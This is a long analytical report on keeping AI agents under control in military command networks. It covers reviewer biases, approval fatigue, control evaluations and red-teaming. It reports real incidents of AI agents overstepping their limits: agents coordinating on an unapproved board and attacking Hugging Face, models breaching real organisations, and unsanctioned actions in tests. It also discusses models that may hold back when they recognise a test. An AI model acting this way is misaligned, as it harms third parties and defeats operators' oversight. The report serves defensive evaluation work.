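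Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, found that AI labels neither significantly improved nor significantly worsened decisions about whether to shoot. In 2024 they showed 54 trainee officers in Australia video clips of people holding objects such as a rifle or a camera, with on-screen labels that were correct, incorrect or absent. In one series of clips, participants made the right decision 78.6 percent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 percent with none and 75.9 percent with incorrect ones. The researchers then blurred the footage for another 27 trainees, and the labels still had no significant effect.

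With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The trainees could also look at the person and judge for themselves, and most remained confident even when they were wrong. Someone approving the movement of a unit 200 kilometres away has no comparable view of the scene.

### Written advice and permission prompts

The aids in these military experiments presented a label, an identification or a target with supporting data. A language model can also argue for its recommendation, but the experiments on this tested civilians. Researchers at three French and Italian universities gave people wrong answers from an AI, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. Accuracy fell from 27 percent without the AI to 9 percent with it, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. The share of "I don't know" answers fell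 from 44 to 3 percent, and paying people for accuracy barely helped.

Questioning the model may not help much either. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 management consultants who tried to check answers from GPT-4, released in 2023. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. An officer who doubts a proposal should therefore check it against a separate source, because questioning the agent gives it another chance to persuade. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, similarly warns that intelligence analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments that sound authoritative, but it argues this rather than measuring it.

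The nearest civilian equivalent to an approving officer is a person who is prompted to decide whether a software agent may take an action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) measured how often people approved actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. With a human in the loop, they approved 96 of 238 such actions, or 40.3 percent. In an automatic mode, they approved 46.1 percent of those that reached a prompt. Among participants who had written their own permission rules, the figure was 66.8 percent. The rules affected which actions these participants had to judge, so the higher figure does not show that writing rules makes people careless.

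Even the lowest of these rates is nearly five times the cadets' 8.3 percent. The stakes may explain some of the difference, since people may not care much if an agent oversteps in an experiment. The wording of the request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A military equivalent would be a request to approve "reassign unit 14" that doesn't mention that unit 14 is the screen.

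### Workload and time pressure

In 80 of those 290 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Users who do answer the prompts get used to them and begin to approve actions without examining them. Perplexity and Anthropic both told a US government consultation that this approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

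*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the related argument that asking for more approvals can reduce safety. It compares a system that sends its reviewer 5 actions a day with one that sends 500. Suppose the second system sends every harmful action to its reviewer, who is tired and approves 60 percent of them, so 40 percent are stopped. If the first system sends only 80 percent of the harmful actions, but its alert reviewer approves just 20 percent of those, it stops 64 percent. The first system does worse than the second if it sends its reviewer fewer than half of the harmful actions. That could easily happen with a hostile agent, which would try to make its actions look unimportant.

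Armed forces may find it hard to limit the number of recommendations people must review. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in the campaign against Iran. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each would take 113 hours a day, or about 14 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under two hours.

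The 20-second figure is disputed. CIGI's *AI at War* takes it from an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that Israeli personnel often approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in less than 20 seconds early in the Gaza war. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, more time per target would have changed few decisions, because the officers would have been correctly applying a permissive rule.

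Experimental evidence on time pressure is limited. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants switched answers about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined a shorter time limit (7 seconds instead of 10) with a more obscured aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A three-second difference is also a poor guide to what happens when a staff has two minutes instead of two hours.

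### Why reviewers miss rare targets

A reviewer with plenty of time may still miss harmful recommendations because they are rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

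Later researchers found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards, skin lesions and signs of cancer in mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not remove it, since studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found it in radiologists and US airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people miss 40 percent or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. It also reports miss rates of up to 30 percent for radiologists and up to 95 percent for baggage screeners.

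One explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report something they rarely see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift of this kind. A simple model shows how it could work. A reviewer gives every recommendation a suspicion score, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless recommendations and *d* for harmful ones. The reviewer objects to anything that scores above a threshold *k*. If a share π of the recommendations is harmful, and missing one is as bad as raising a false alarm, the threshold that minimises mistakes is

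k = d/2 + ln((1 − π)/π)/d

As π falls, the second term grows and the threshold rises. The table uses *d* = 3, which gives a miss rate close to Wolfe's 7 percent when half the recommendations are harmful.

| Share of recommendations that are harmful | Threshold | Harmful ones missed | Harmless ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.0 | 51% | 0.1% |
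| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | 94% | 0.0002% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling harmful recommendations from harmless ones in every row. Wolfe's participants missed 30 percent of targets at a prevalence of 1 in 100, so they adjusted less than the model's reviewer does. A commander could tell the reviewer that a miss is far worse than a false alarm, which would lower the threshold again. But a reviewer who kept the threshold at 1.5 would object to about 670 harmless recommendations in every 10,000 to catch one harmful one, and the staff would probably stop listening.

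Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attributed most misses to wandering attention. They tested 60 members of the public with targets in 10 or 50 percent of trials. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Shorter shifts might help a reviewer whose mind wanders, but would not change the judgment of an attentive reviewer with good reason to expect the next recommendation to be harmless.

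In either case, a control evaluation full of attacks would keep reviewers unusually alert and overstate how many harmful proposals they would catch in service. If half of the proposals in a test are harmful and officers approve 7 percent of the harmful ones, they might approve 30 percent or more in service, where only one proposal in many thousands is harmful. The aircraft experiments have this weakness, since about half of the advice was wrong. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An agent that gave good advice for months would therefore be more likely to get a harmful proposal approved.

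The prevalence research deals mainly with images, while officers mostly read text and maps. The reasons for expecting the effect also apply to text and maps, but its size in a headquarters is unknown.

### Inserting test cases into daily work

Testing officers at the real rate of attack would take too long. If one recommendation in 10,000 were harmful, a tester would need a million recommendations to observe 100 harmful ones, which would take eight years at 340 a day. A tester can instead insert harmless test cases into ordinary work. At a rate of 1 in 100, collecting 100 cases would take about a month. If the officers missed 30 of them, the estimated miss rate would be 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

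Many airports already test baggage screeners with fake threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that add pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives to X-rays of real bags. Many countries require these systems, which are meant to improve detection and also identify screeners who miss too many threats.

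The evidence that inserted cases improve detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues later tried, only short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also caused more false alarms. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together. In a 2016 study of mammogram screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted cases did no better than having two people screen each image. A second officer at a headquarters might therefore be as useful as inserted cases, if that officer reviews each proposal separately.

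Inserted cases are still useful for measurement, even if they do not make anyone more alert. But they also change the conditions being measured, because an officer might then see a harmful proposal every day instead of every few years. The simplest solution is to keep inserting cases at the same rate for as long as the agent is in use, so that officers work under the conditions in which they were tested.

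The test cases have to resemble real attacks. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that inserted X-ray images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes may do well on them and still miss a real bomb. In a headquarters, a red team would have to write new proposals regularly, basing them on the current operation and matching the agent's usual style.

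Mistakes would also be more dangerous than at an airport. If an officer approves a false proposal to move the screening unit, somebody has to stop the order before it leaves headquarters, and they could fail to do so during a crisis. A commander might reasonably suspend the insertions when fighting starts. The measured rate would then come from quieter days, when officers had more time and fewer proposals to review.

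## Recorded cases of systems with more access than intended

Officers can stop only the harmful proposals they see. If an agent has an unrecorded route to a unit, it can use that route without asking anyone, so the officers' success in catching bad advice is a poor guide to what the agent can reach. Operators sometimes discover that their users or agents had more access than they believed. The clearest public military example involves ordinary software users. The examples with AI agents come from tests that AI companies and a government institute ran outside any headquarters.

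### A battlefield platform open to every user

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new battlefield platform, which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with live data. Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". A Reuters report, which BNN Bloomberg published as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, describes the memo.

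Any authorised user of the Army's NGC2 platform could open all its applications and data, regardless of clearance or duties. The platform did not log what users did. It also hosted third-party software that the Army had not assessed for security. One of these applications had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote in a memo. The memo also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight, according to *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025).

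Suppose a supply clerk's job requires 5 applications out of 40. On a platform like this, the clerk can use all 40, and so could an AI agent running under the clerk's account. Without logs, nobody could establish afterwards whether the agent had used the other 35, so a lack of reported misuse would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

The platform was already involved in tasking weapons. In a live-fire exercise that Anduril described that September, soldiers used it to fire 26 howitzer missions. But the published parts of the memo concern access to applications and information, and do not establish that any user could have ordered the guns to fire. An application may let anyone open it and still require further authority before it sends an order, so an evaluator would have to test separately whether a user could send one.

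Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army sort through and reduce security problems.

All three replies are compatible with the memo. Palantir's software could be free of flaws and the prototype could still let every user see everything, because the fault would then lie in how the system assigned permissions. The Army also deserves credit for finding the problem in its own review while NGC2 was still a prototype. But none of the replies included a test result showing what an ordinary user could open after the fixes.

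Such a test would take little effort. The tester picks combinations of user and application that the rules forbid, then tries each one. On the prototype that Chiulli described, the first attempt would have succeeded. If a better platform blocked 300 forbidden combinations chosen at random, the tester could be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of all forbidden combinations were open. That limit is still fairly loose. If 500 users were each barred from 35 applications, up to about 175 forbidden combinations could still be open.

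### What the Army reported in 2026

On 22 June 2026, the Army announced a common data baseline for NGC2, a shared layer of software through which two divisions will manage and exchange data. Anduril leads the work, and Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, supply other parts. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), the decision drew on ten months of exercises, including one in May in which a division faced cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats. The announcement does not mention user access or activity logs. Because the divisions share the layer, the Army can correct a permissions mistake for both at once, but a new mistake could also affect both.

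In August, officials gave more detail on security in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. By then, NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform, and scanning continues while it is in use. The Army has turned away vendors that could not meet its security requirements. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the platform's cyber defences alongside other tests over the past year.

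These measures address the memo's complaint about unassessed software fairly directly. They are less informative about access, because a code scan checks a program for flaws, and an agent with clean code could pass even if it had far too many permissions. The Army may well have restricted access and started keeping logs, and it has good reasons not to publish the details, but outsiders cannot confirm those changes from these public statements.

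During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically cut it off while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. The safeguard acted without waiting for a person, which is encouraging. Axios does not report what the investigators found, so the application could have been hostile or faulty. Because the tools responded to unusual behaviour, they might miss a force-allocation agent that slipped one bad move into a long list of sensible ones.

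Convenience also affects access. An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to redesign it so that soldiers log in once and further checks run in the background. The change was probably necessary, since soldiers tend to bypass security that stops them working. But it makes security depend more on the background checks, because an agent running on a logged-in tablet would not need to enter another password.

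### AI agents that acted outside their tests

In the AI cases, operators were testing agents and intended the effects to stay within the test.

| Operator | What the operator intended | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents would work in isolation from one another | They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Agents would act only within cybersecurity evaluations | Three models breached three real organisations |
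| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Agents would have internet access but act only within the exercise | They took 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs |

Hugging Face itself detected the OpenAI intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, and was still checking whether the incident had affected customer data.

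OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Operators can switch off a hostile agent only if they know it is hostile, and here the victim found out first. A military unit that received a false order might not raise the alarm as Hugging Face did, because the order would come through the usual channels and look like any other.

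Until late August, people believed that one or two agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, when the number was roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An operator who had found and stopped two agents in July might have thought the incident was over.

The higher figure comes from METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. This is much better evidence than a company's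 account alone, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI to know what happened before and after that week.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and the evaluations went back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations, which let the agents reach real organisations from an environment that should have confined them. Because three different models were involved, replacing one would not have been enough, and the operator also had to correct the environment.

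AISI's case differs because the institute had knowingly given its agents internet access, so a list of their permissions would have been accurate. An evaluator who only compared that list with the actual connections would have found nothing wrong. The evaluator would also have needed to ask what an agent could do with each connection if it ignored its instructions.

The 19 unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had fallen at random, about 18 runs would have contained at least one. Agents that had overstepped once may have been more likely to do so again, or certain tasks may have made such actions more likely. If AISI had been able to end each run immediately after its first unsanctioned action, it would have prevented 9 of the 19, but not the 10 that came first in their runs.

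### Links between agents that no inventory listed

OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared message board that the company had not approved. A board that all of them can read and write connects every pair of agents, and 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. An evaluator who looked for omissions by adding one missing arrow at a time would have greatly underestimated the board's effect. The evaluator would do better to also add a hypothetical shared node connected to every agent and recalculate the reach.

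About 58 percent of the agents that exchanged messages later joined the attack. They were acting on their own, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so a large group of agents can combine against a target without an outside enemy's involvement. Agents in a headquarters could leave messages for each other in many places, such as shared maps, logs and status reports, and removing these would make the agents much less useful.

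Some security specialists think ordinary precautions would prevent most such incidents. In Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026), Aleksandar Valjarevic, who runs the cybersecurity company HelpAG, argues that organisations forget to apply basic security controls to AI, and that these incidents should not happen when the work is done properly. The Army memo supports his argument, since activity logs and limits on user access are among the most basic security controls. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations probably support it too.

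His argument is less convincing for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI has since restricted internet access in its research systems, which is a basic control and should help. But controls on individual accounts would not necessarily reveal hundreds of agents working together, because each agent might do only a small and unremarkable part of the job. The defender would also have to compare activity across agents.

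### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command gives a more reassuring account of the agents it is developing for the Army's networks. In August 2026, its commander, Lieutenant General Eubank, said that 17 "agentic mission elements" and similar teams were searching the defence network every day and that humans remained responsible for all risk, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*. By October, the command had planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. Eubank said that none of its agents "have strayed to this point", according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

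US Army Cyber Command trains its agents in a sandbox before they work on the Army's network. Each agent has the same role as a human operator and, according to Eubank, is "only allowed to do so much". A governance board decides whether an agent may carry out a task unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

The command's practice of widening permissions in small steps is sensible because it limits the damage any one mistake can do. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends a stricter version for agents that write software, in which an agent's authority grows one step at a time within a defined class of actions, good performance in one class does not count towards another, and some actions always require approval. Under this rule, six months of sorting security alerts well would not count towards permission to disconnect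 a computer. It is unclear from Eubank's description whether the Army's board separates classes of action in this way.

Jarmak also stresses that an agent's blast radius depends on what it is able to do, and that a warning in its instructions does not reduce it. In one incident Jarmak discusses, the same failure could affect both a database and the data needed to restore it. The equivalent for the Army would be a network agent that could also alter the backup settings or logs that staff would use to undo its work. A board that approves tasks one by one could miss this unless somebody also checks everything the agent's account can access.

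Eubank's claim that no agent had strayed comes from the organisation that builds and supervises the agents. He attributed the record to the command's "tight framework" and, in the published accounts, cited no outside review. He may be right, but in the second week of July OpenAI could have said the same about its own agents in good faith, because it had not yet noticed what they were doing.

The agents' speed makes straying harder to notice. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, each daily check-in would cover about three months of an officer's work. The human team might check only a sample or only the results, and could then miss an action unrelated to the assigned task. Automatic logs of every connection would help, provided the agent cannot change them.

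Even a perfectly accurate record would be short, since only 54 days separate Eubank's August remarks from his October ones. If the agents ran throughout and nothing went wrong, the 95 percent upper bound on how often they stray is about 3 incidents in 54 days, or roughly 20 a year. If the human checkers would notice only half of all incidents, the bound doubles to roughly 40 a year. The true rate may be far lower. The record also comes from a period of narrow permissions and constant supervision, so it is weak evidence of how the agents will behave once the command loosens the restrictions.

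Later plans would give the Army's agents more freedom to act. Under Project Griffin, the Army wants a central AI component that detects attacks on its networks and responds within limits set by human operators. MeriTalk reported that the Army intended to announce awards to two companies on 16 October, starting with the part that takes action. DefenseScoop reported that the component would work through existing tools such as endpoint management systems, which let administrators control many computers at once. If such a tool managed 10,000 computers and the operators' limits covered 200, the component's authorised reach would be 200 and its maximum reach 10,000. The software would have to enforce the limits to keep the component from acting on the other 9,800.

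A speaker on the project called the Hugging Face incident a reality check and warned that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed if adversaries attacked them. The project's design follows Zero Trust, but early military versions of Zero Trust did not always work in DOT&E's tests.

The Army has also reportedly begun work on offensive agents that would operate inside enemy networks with as little human oversight as possible. *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, in Tom's Hardware, relays a 19 October account in The Intercept that cited leaked documents. The programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is an early prototype, so it does not contradict Eubank's statement that humans oversee all current work. Its agents would send few reports to stay hidden, so operators would know least about what an agent had reached when it was acting most independently. Hyrum Anderson,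 head of the AI security company Abundant, asked whether such an agent might damage an American water utility on the way to its target because the enemy had been operating from there.

### Incidents without a count of deployments

After July, no evaluator can assume that agents will stay isolated just because their operator designed the test that way. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Nobody has published the number of comparable deployments without an incident, so how often isolation fails is unknown. Fifty incidents would be a rate of 1 in 2,000 if there were 100,000 deployments, but 1 in 2 million if there were 100 million, and a military buyer might treat those two risks very differently.

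The number of incidents is also uncertain. An intrusion enters the record only if somebody notices it, traces it to an agent and makes it public. Hugging Face had the skills to detect and analyse an attack by AI agents, but a small supplier of military parts might not. There is no obvious way to count incidents either, since the July attack could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that misbehaved.

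AISI's test is an exception because the number of runs is known. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 percent if the runs were independent. That rate should not be used in calculations for a headquarters, because these agents had been given hacking tasks and an open internet connection. An agent that schedules fuel deliveries would have less occasion to attack outsiders, but it might have more opportunity to misdirect a convoy.

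Counts of incidents over time can mislead because they don't account for the number of deployments. Khaleej Times reported in November that OpenAI expects cases of AI agents compromising infrastructure to become more "commonplace" as the technology advances. If the number of deployments grew tenfold while the rate of incidents per deployment halved, there would be five times as many incidents even though each agent had become safer.

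METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. To calculate how often incidents occur, the companies would also have to log uneventful deployments and the access each agent had at the time. Army Cyber Command is well placed to keep such logs because its staff already meet every agent team daily and could record what each agent did and what it was able to open that day.

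## Whether a sandbox result holds for a command network

In the 12-battalion example, an agent may task four battalions directly and can only make recommendations about the other eight. Suppose a red team takes the agent's place in a sandbox, tries 1,000 times to send a harmful order straight to one of those eight, and succeeds five times. The buyer would like to conclude that a hostile agent in a real headquarters could task little more than its own four battalions. The test took place somewhere else, so this conclusion also needs an argument, which has five premises:

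- The red team's attacker is at least as able as the agent would be if it were hostile.
- The safeguards work in the headquarters as they did in the sandbox.
- The agent has the same links in both places.
- The test counts harm in units that matter to the commander.
- Nothing relevant changes after the test.

An evaluator who is 90 percent sure of each premise, for independent reasons, can be only 59 percent sure that all five hold.

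### The lack of a direct test

A control evaluation in a working headquarters would make much of this argument unnecessary. Nobody appears to have published one for a military command network, although classified tests may exist and a public one could be hard to find.

The nearest public programme is SABER, in which the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is building a red team for battlefield AI. DARPA acknowledges that researchers usually test attacks on military AI in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the security risks of using these systems in operations remain largely unknown. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said there is no well-developed way to assess deployed systems under operational conditions.

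AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes a plan with four months of preparation followed by nine months of exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop evaluation tools for AI-enabled ground and air systems and take part in field tests.

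SABER's red teams attack AI systems from outside, whereas a control evaluation puts the attacker in the AI's place. The programme could still help if it published how often the same attack works in a laboratory and in the field, because evaluators would then have some evidence of how much results change between the two. Until then, anyone who applies a sandbox result to a headquarters has to defend the five premises.

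### The assurance case

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Richard and colleagues used this idea to examine how armed forces test AI agents for command and control. They are mainly concerned about cases where the claim and the evidence look sound but nobody has examined the argument. In the battalion example, the claim is that the agent can task little more than its own four battalions, the evidence is five successes in 1,000 attempts, and the argument is the five premises.

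For their review, Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. They extracted 240 practices, counting a practice only if the document made clear what the test examined, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen people from military testing, defence procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy, whom they found through personal contacts. They used the descriptions of the methods to infer eight assumptions that testers make about the system under test.

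| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can divide behaviour into classes and sample each class | Two unit moves in the same class can have very different consequences |
| Specifiable inputs | They know in advance what information the system will receive | The agent chooses its sources as it works |
| Fixed integration surface | They know every connected system before deployment | The agent gains tools, data feeds and subagents in service |
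| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials sample one stable process | Small early differences grow over a long task |
| Current evidence | A result stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory changes the agent while its software version stays the same |
| Stable objective | The system keeps the goal it had in the test | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Subagents' plans can be valid separately and conflict when combined |
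| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | The agent works faster than people can follow |

Richard and colleagues looked at testing in general, and a control evaluation depends on some of these assumptions much less than an ordinary test does. It treats the agent as hostile from the start, so a shift in the agent's objective does not undermine the result. But it still depends heavily on a fixed integration surface, current evidence and composability. If one of these assumptions fails, a hostile agent may be able to reach a battalion by a route the red team never had.

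Supervisability matters just as much. Richard and colleagues identified it as an assumption but did not assess how testers could provide evidence for it. Such evidence would require experiments on people, which their review did not cover, and a stable record of the agent's performance to judge how far operators should rely on it.

The review drew on public documents, and classified programmes or informal practices may already fill some of the gaps those documents suggest. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no tests of their own. Their list is a good guide to where the argument might fail, but it contains no estimate of how often that happens.

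### Whether the red team is as able as the agent

A hostile agent in a headquarters could have big advantages over a red team in a sandbox. It might spend months learning which proposals each officer approves, while the red team has a few weeks and works with stand-ins for those officers. It might also be a newer and more skilled model than the one the red team used.

One way to avoid this problem is to argue that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepted this argument for the models of its time but warned that it might soon stop applying. Since then, models have taken over AISI's hardest simulated company network, so a military buyer should not count on an agent's lack of skill.

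The red team can best answer this objection by building its attacker from the same model as the agent and prompting it or training it further to cause harm. The testers can also give the attacker the agent's accumulated memory and a record of the officers' past decisions, so that it starts with what the agent would have learned in months of service. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests that evaluators can also show that the safety margin is large enough to keep the total risk acceptable if conditions change.

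For a sandbox result to hold for a command network, the model has to try its hardest when it plays the attacker. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, reports that in some alignment tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. A model that recognises a test might hold back. Testers can check for this by comparing its attacks with those of human experts, and should suspect it if the humans do much better.

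With these precautions, the premise is reasonable for one named model at the time of the test. It may not hold for that model's successor, so the buyer has to repeat the test on the new model before switching to it.

### Whether the safeguards work in the same way

The gateway in the battalion example, the software that checks each order, can be identical in the sandbox and the command network. Monitors and people are harder to reproduce. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that the Army monitoring platform Panoptic Junction detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. That figure may not apply to an agent that misuses its legitimate permissions. Approving officers may also do worse in service than in a test because they see harmful proposals much less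 often.

Another objection is that stopping the agent after an alert does almost no harm in a sandbox, since nobody needs its work. In a headquarters, stopping it may harm the mission, which affects whether a sensible commander will do it.

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 80 percent of harmful proposals and 1 percent of harmless ones. A flagged proposal then has about a 7 percent chance of being harmful. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if this chance is greater than the harm stopping would cause divided by the harm it would prevent. If stopping would cause a hundredth as much harm as it would prevent, the threshold is 1 percent and the commander should stop the agent. If the headquarters is under attack and stopping would cause a fifth as much harm as it would prevent, the threshold is 20 percent and the commander should let the agent continue, even though the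 monitor is just as accurate.

Stopping an agent can also become more disruptive over time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence ministry that gives an agent control over military supplies. Over six months, the agent reroutes supplies according to its own assessment of threats, and the staff struggle to override it without disrupting operations. When supplies run short, forward positions don't have enough. The mechanism is plausible because a staff that stops planning deliveries will gradually lose the ability to plan them.

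Evaluators can answer much of this objection by including the consequences of a halt in the test. After each halt, the staff should continue the mission without the agent, and the evaluators should record what the staff lose. Designers can also provide less disruptive responses than a complete halt, such as holding back only the flagged proposal. If staff regularly practise working without the agent, they will have less reason to hesitate before halting it. But these measures require a real staff in a realistic exercise, so a software sandbox alone cannot establish that the safeguards work the same way in a command network.

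### Whether the links are the same

A system's integration surface is the set of databases, platforms, tools and other agents it exchanges data with. Testers normally define it before deployment. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent's surface can grow after deployment, since many designs let the agent take on new tools or subagents. The force-allocation agent in their scenario is similarly meant to start making recommendations about new units when they come under the commander's control.

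The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of connections. Suppose an agent is connected to 10 systems and testers have checked all 45 pairs. If the agent later gains connections to five more systems, there will be 105 pairs, and the tests will have covered fewer than half.

In another of their scenarios, several allied countries connect their national agents to a coalition agent. When a new country joins, it brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The list of connections that testers certified and the boundary that determined what each country was responsible for are then both out of date. Engineers might see adding the country as a routine software connection, even though it changes who can influence whose forces.

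The sandbox may also have links that its designers did not intend, as in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models at first mistook real targets for simulated ones because their instructions stated that the internet was unavailable. The paper recommends verifying outgoing connections independently and monitoring traffic from a place the agent does not control.

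The best response to these problems is to enforce the same limits on the agent's connections in the sandbox and on the command network. Software outside the agent can refuse every connection that is not on an approved list, and the testers can use the same list in the sandbox. The commander loses some flexibility because each new connection has to wait for a check. This seems reasonable for connections that can carry orders, but it would be hard to justify for every weather feed. The list also doesn't stop officers from passing on the agent's advice by radio.

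### Whether a test of one agent applies to a group

Agents often exchange ordinary language instead of data in a fixed format, so even a complete list of the links between them would not show how they influence each other. A red team that attacks one agent in isolation therefore misses the influence that agent would have on the agents linked to it.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) that shows how misleading testing models separately can be. Two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time when an attacker used them alone, but the attacker succeeded 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment did not involve a command network, and the attacker deliberately chose how to combine the models. But it refutes the general assumption that safe components make a safe system.

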